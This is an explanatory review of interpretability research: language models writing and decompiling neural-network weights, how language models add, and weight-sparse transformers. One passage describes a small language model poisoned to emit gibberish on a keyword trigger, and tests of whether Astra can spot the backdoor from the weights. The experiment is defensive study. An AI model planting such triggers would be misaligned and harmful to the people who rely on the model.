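On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of a small network directly, which they call weight-space programming. Astra received the source code of a miniature version of the arcade game Breakout and replied with all 20,486 weights of a network that plays it. Astra could not run code, or train or test the network. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning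 algorithm. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) has since applied the idea to a network that steers a real tractor.

In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiments in three days at the Alan Turing Institute in London. Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Its networks averaged 66 on a second game, Asterix, compared with 53 in the MIT report. On a third game, Seaquest, they reached about half the MIT score.

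Astra could have copied a Breakout network from its training data. To test this, Goworek and colleagues invented two versions of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's network for the ordinary game scored almost nothing on either, but the networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both, so it was evidently working from the rules.

The comparison with PPO does not show that written weights beat training, because the PPO run they beat was poor. Goworek and colleagues point out that other researchers have reported a score of about 679 for a well-tuned version of PPO on this game, although the scoring may differ.

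The written networks look very different from trained ones:

| | Astra's network | Claude Opus 5.5's network | Network trained with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights in use | 4% | 6% | Nearly all |
| Typical (median) size of those weights | 10 | 30 | 0.08 |
| Largest weight | 1,000 | 108 | Below 9 |

Astra used 815 of the 20,486 weights and 6 of the 32 neurons in the first layer. Two of these neurons track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. This layer's weights are so large that its neurons act as on/off switches.

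Results from older language models suggest how the newer ones do this. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 could write a good Breakout strategy as a Python program, which scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Goworek and colleagues conclude that the new skill is translating programs into weights.

### Recovering the program

If the networks are translated programs, someone should be able to translate them back. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Opus 5.5 and, separately, to another session of Astra. Both had the weights, the rules and the game's source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Each wrote a Python program in a few minutes.

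Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Over 1,000 games, the programs and the network all had an average score of 502.9. The two models also gave the same account of the neurons, and their account matched the design Astra had described when it wrote the network. Neither model found any connection to the bricks, which don't affect the network's moves.

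The method also worked on bad networks. Programs decompiled from three other written networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, reproduced their behaviour, including their flaws, in every state tested. By contrast, the circuits for the "John and Mary" task reproduced the model's correct answers but not most of its mistakes.

Large weights made one of the recovered programs more general. Astra's switches always turn fully on or off, the same kind of signal restoration that keeps computer chips exact, so its program matches the network even on boards that could never occur in a game. Opus 5.5's decision neurons have weights of only 3 and −3, and exact rules describe them only for boards that can occur.

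This is the cleanest case of exact recovery on a network that does something recognisable, and it provides a control that studies of trained networks lack. But Goworek and colleagues did not decompile a trained network, so their result is not direct evidence about trained networks. A network that learned Breakout through PPO might follow a similar strategy spread across thousands of small weights, or it might follow no strategy that anyone could state.

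### A task without an obvious program

Breakout suits a program because its board is a grid of zeros and ones, and a player can do well just by working out where the ball will land and going there. Goworek and colleagues therefore asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without access to the images.

| Method | Accuracy on handwritten digits |
|---|---|
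| Weights written by Astra (average of three networks) | 49.6% |
| Compare each image with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
| Network of the same design trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra designed detectors for strokes, loops and patches of ink, then matched them against several imagined versions of each digit. Its networks recognised 74 to 86 per cent of 0s and 1s but only 17 to 23 per cent of 9s. Random guessing would get about 10 per cent right, so Astra's knowledge of what digits look like was useful but far too vague.

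The middle row of the table suggests that there is a program for digit recognition. Comparing an image with ten averages is an exact procedure that anyone can follow, and it gets most digits right. Astra lacked the values in those averages, 7,840 numbers that come from the data. A readable procedure can therefore depend on a long list of measurements that nobody could work out by thinking about the task.

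The trained network has about 26,500 weights and gets another 15 per cent of the images right. The extra correct answers might come from a few more readable rules, a longer list of measurements or many small adjustments with no pattern. The experiment does not distinguish between these, and it covers only one such task.

### Reading networks that learned from data

Takehi and colleagues also reported that Astra can identify what a trained network does from its raw weights. In the replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, three for each of four trained networks. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance.

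Most of the information comes from the first layer. Each of its weights multiplies an input for a known square of the board and a known kind of object, such as the player or an obstacle. Training changes the weight in proportion to that input. If that kind of object never appears on the square, the input is always zero and the weight keeps its small starting value. The larger weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object appeared. A person can also see this map in a heatmap of the first layer, which shows Breakout's paddle along the bottom row and the corridors of Pac-Man's maze.

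Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the MIT researchers had not used, two of them newly invented. Astra recovered the layouts well but mostly missed the rules. An early network for Whac-A-Mole used only six of the game's nine holes, and Astra found those six. The player in that game hits a mole by choosing to do nothing, but Astra described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. In another game, a spaceship fires the bullets that the player must dodge, and Astra never identified where they came from. It did better in one of its three attempts at a shooting game. The player never leaves the middle row, yet the weights for "up" and "down" were strong, so Astra inferred that these actions fire at targets.

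Language models were harder still. Goworek and colleagues trained a small model to produce gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared, then gave Astra the weights of that model and a clean one. Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 attempts when it had been poisoned throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it had been poisoned at the end, which is close to guessing. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

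In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tested how much of such reading comes from familiarity with public datasets. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 the weights of several image classifiers, about 125,000 for each, and no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the dataset's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Opus 5.5 named the dataset and pointed to a real pattern in the last layer that separates these two groups.

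Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, so that the vehicles moved to 2, 4, 5 and 7. The network worked as well as before. Opus 5.5 used the weights to find the group of four at its new position, but it named the classes from memory, in the standard order, so it labelled automobiles and trucks as deer and horses. It interpreted nine pairs of classes and got all of them wrong.

Opus 5.5 made a similar error with a 99.57 per cent accurate network trained on satellite images, which it described as a classifier of animal photographs. It correctly linked a feature for dark green to one of the outputs, but named that output "frog" instead of "trees".

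Ahmed tested one model, mostly once per condition, and notes that following 125,000 weights by hand in a single reply may be impossible for any reader. The failures therefore depend as much on the reader as on the network. They show only that Opus 5.5 did not trace an algorithm in the middle layers, which may still contain one.

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found the same unevenness across 42 tasks, this time with numerical tools allowed but strict limits on running the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1-sol, the best model overall on the tasks it attempted, averaged 0.93 on reading weights, 0.86 on writing networks from scratch and 0.57 on repairs. No model repaired a language model nearly as well as training could. Every model scored below 0.25 on compressing a network without data. Compression requires knowing which weights can be removed, and this may be hard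 to tell without seeing the inputs on which they matter.

Astra's skill at writing programs into weights therefore doesn't carry over to finding programs in trained weights. Fazl Barez, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, thinks Astra probably learned such skills from earlier experiments by people. If so, the methods it learned work on small networks but are limited on large ones.

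### How language models add

Addition separates the two questions more clearly, because it certainly has a short program. The method taught in school, adding one column at a time and carrying, works for numbers of any length. Small recurrent networks can learn it in a form that MIPS extracts as code. Two studies examined how language models add when they answer without written working, and neither found column-by-column carrying.

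In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. They swapped activations between arithmetic prompts to find the parts that affect the answer, then looked at individual neurons in those parts. Many of the important neurons follow simple rules of thumb. A neuron might respond when one of the numbers lies in a certain range, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by some number. It then raises the scores of the answers that fit.

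Such rules can produce an exact answer even though each is vague. Suppose that, for 27 + 35, one neuron boosts every answer from 50 to 69, another boosts answers ending in 2, and a third boosts answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Only 62 gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the neurons by type of rule and found that disabling those whose rules applied to a given sum damaged the model's answers much more than disabling other neurons did. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither a general algorithm nor a memorised table. They also examined versions of Pythia saved during training and found that the heuristics were already the main source of correct answers early on and had not replaced some other method.

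Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama-3.1-8B. They started with how the models represent numbers rather than with neurons, and found that a number's activations fit a shape like a coiled spring. One component grows steadily with the number, and the others are positions on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100.

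They propose that the models add by rotation, much like the network that adds modulo 113. On the circle that repeats every 100, 27 lies at 97.2 degrees and 35 at 126. These angles add up to 223.2 degrees, which is the position of 62. Since 162 has the same position as 62 on all four circles, the model needs the steady component to distinguish them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the account by replacing activations with the values that the spring predicts, which preserved much of the models' ability to add. They also traced which attention heads bring the two numbers together and which layers build the spring for the answer, but they could not determine the exact operation that turns two springs into a third. The account also fitted Llama less well than the other models.

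### Whether the two accounts conflict

Both accounts can be true of the same neuron. Consider one whose activation is ReLU(cos(2π(s − 2)/10)), where s is the sum:

| Last digit of the sum | Activation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.81 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.31 |
| 5 to 9 | 0 |

This looks like a rule of thumb for sums that end in about 2 when neurons are studied one at a time, but like one sample of a wave that repeats every 10 when the whole layer is studied. Yip and colleagues showed how sums of many such neurons can produce a precise cosine in networks that add modulo 59. A large part of the bag of heuristics could therefore be pieces of a trigonometric calculation.

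The accounts do conflict over how much order there is among the neurons. If the rotation account were complete, the neurons would have to fit together like the rectangles under a curve, and their angles and weights would follow a formula. A bag of heuristics needs no such relation. Nikankin and colleagues also found neurons with rules that don't come naturally from circles, such as one that responds when the two numbers are equal. An experiment could replace all the relevant neurons with the values that a rotation formula predicts and check whether the model still gives the same answers, including the wrong ones, but neither study went that far.

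Until someone does, the safest description is that these models contain a partly regular method for adding. A short formula describes the regular part, but the size of the rest is unknown. Either way, training found a different method from the general one people use. This may be because a single pass through a fixed number of layers favours methods that work in parallel over carrying one digit at a time.

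### Training networks to have fewer connections

If ordinary training doesn't favour clean programs, researchers can change the training. The OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, so it cannot easily spread a concept across many others.

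They then chose 20 simple tasks in which the model decides between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged the model's performance on that task.

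The simplest circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text is closed with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. This is easy to express in RASP as a program that selects the position with an opening mark and then reads its type. Training arrived here at almost the same program that a person would have written for Tracr.

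A second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, which depends on whether it is inside another list. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The averaging step is the "fraction of x" program from *Tracr*, with an opening bracket in place of the x. A programmer would instead keep a count, adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing one.

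An attention head can easily compute an average, but averaging gives the wrong answer on long inputs. In a simplified case, two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. Among 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so the model would treat the nested list as flat. The researchers predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They could also make the model treat a flat list as nested by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before it. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the failure is probably not a by-product of the sparse training.

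The bracket task has a short, correct program, but training found a short, incorrect one that usually works. Anyone who had only tested whether the model closed short lists properly might have concluded that it counts. The result also supports mechanistic explanation, because a description that predicts new mistakes captures more than the task.

### Whether the parts became exact

Sparse training made circuits smaller, but only some of the neurons in them have a single meaning across all the training data. In more complicated tasks, a concept is often still spread over several parts that also have other functions, though much less so than in ordinary models. Some features also carry information in how strongly they are active. For example, the size of the bracket signal represents the depth of nesting, so a description that recorded only whether the signal was on or off would not capture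 the computation.

The circuits are also less separate from the rest of the model than their size suggests. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the researchers left out further parts with another 1,217. They think someone could find the quotation circuit without knowing the task in advance, but that this would be hard for the bracket circuit. They chose the circuits they examined by hand because these seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

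Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, fewer connections mean simpler circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of connections improves both the circuits and the predictions, but the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best.

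They tried instead to use sparse models to understand ordinary ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar change on another task had a weaker effect. This suggests that the two models share some variables, though the bridge is itself trained and could be responsible for part of the match.

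### Whether the data sets a floor

More efficient training methods might produce cleaner circuits, but they could not make every explanation short. There are fewer than 2^n descriptions shorter than n bits, so most sets of facts that take n bits to list have no description much shorter than the list. If a network has learned the million random phone numbers, a complete account of its answers needs about 23 million bits, however clean its circuits are. Language models learn many names, dates and spellings that follow no rule, so a complete account of a language model must be long. The OpenAI researchers also raise the more pessimistic possibility that capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

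Stored facts certainly set a minimum length for the program, but as Bushnaq pointed out, they are easy to understand, and the difficult part is how the model retrieves them. The counting argument does not require the retrieval procedure to be long. The minimum length is a serious objection only if the irregular information is mixed into the procedure, as thousands of exceptions about when each rule applies. The digit experiment does not settle whether this happens. A list of ten average images plus a simple rule accounts for 82 per cent of the answers, but nobody has shown what form the rest takes.

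The floor also depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the blogger testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire's claim that neurons are already readable is based on. The post proposes tests on unusual material, such as invented patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, strings of random words, and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. A description that is short for ordinary text can need many additions to cover such cases. The post also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. By contrast, the OpenAI researchers made part of their training data deliberately simple and repetitive Python, which they hoped would make circuits easier to find in small models, though they did not test whether it did.

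Training can produce a long description even where the data allows a short one. Without weight decay or similar regularisation, the networks trained on addition modulo 113 only memorised the training answers, which take some 26,000 bits to list, although the much shorter rotation rule fits the same data.
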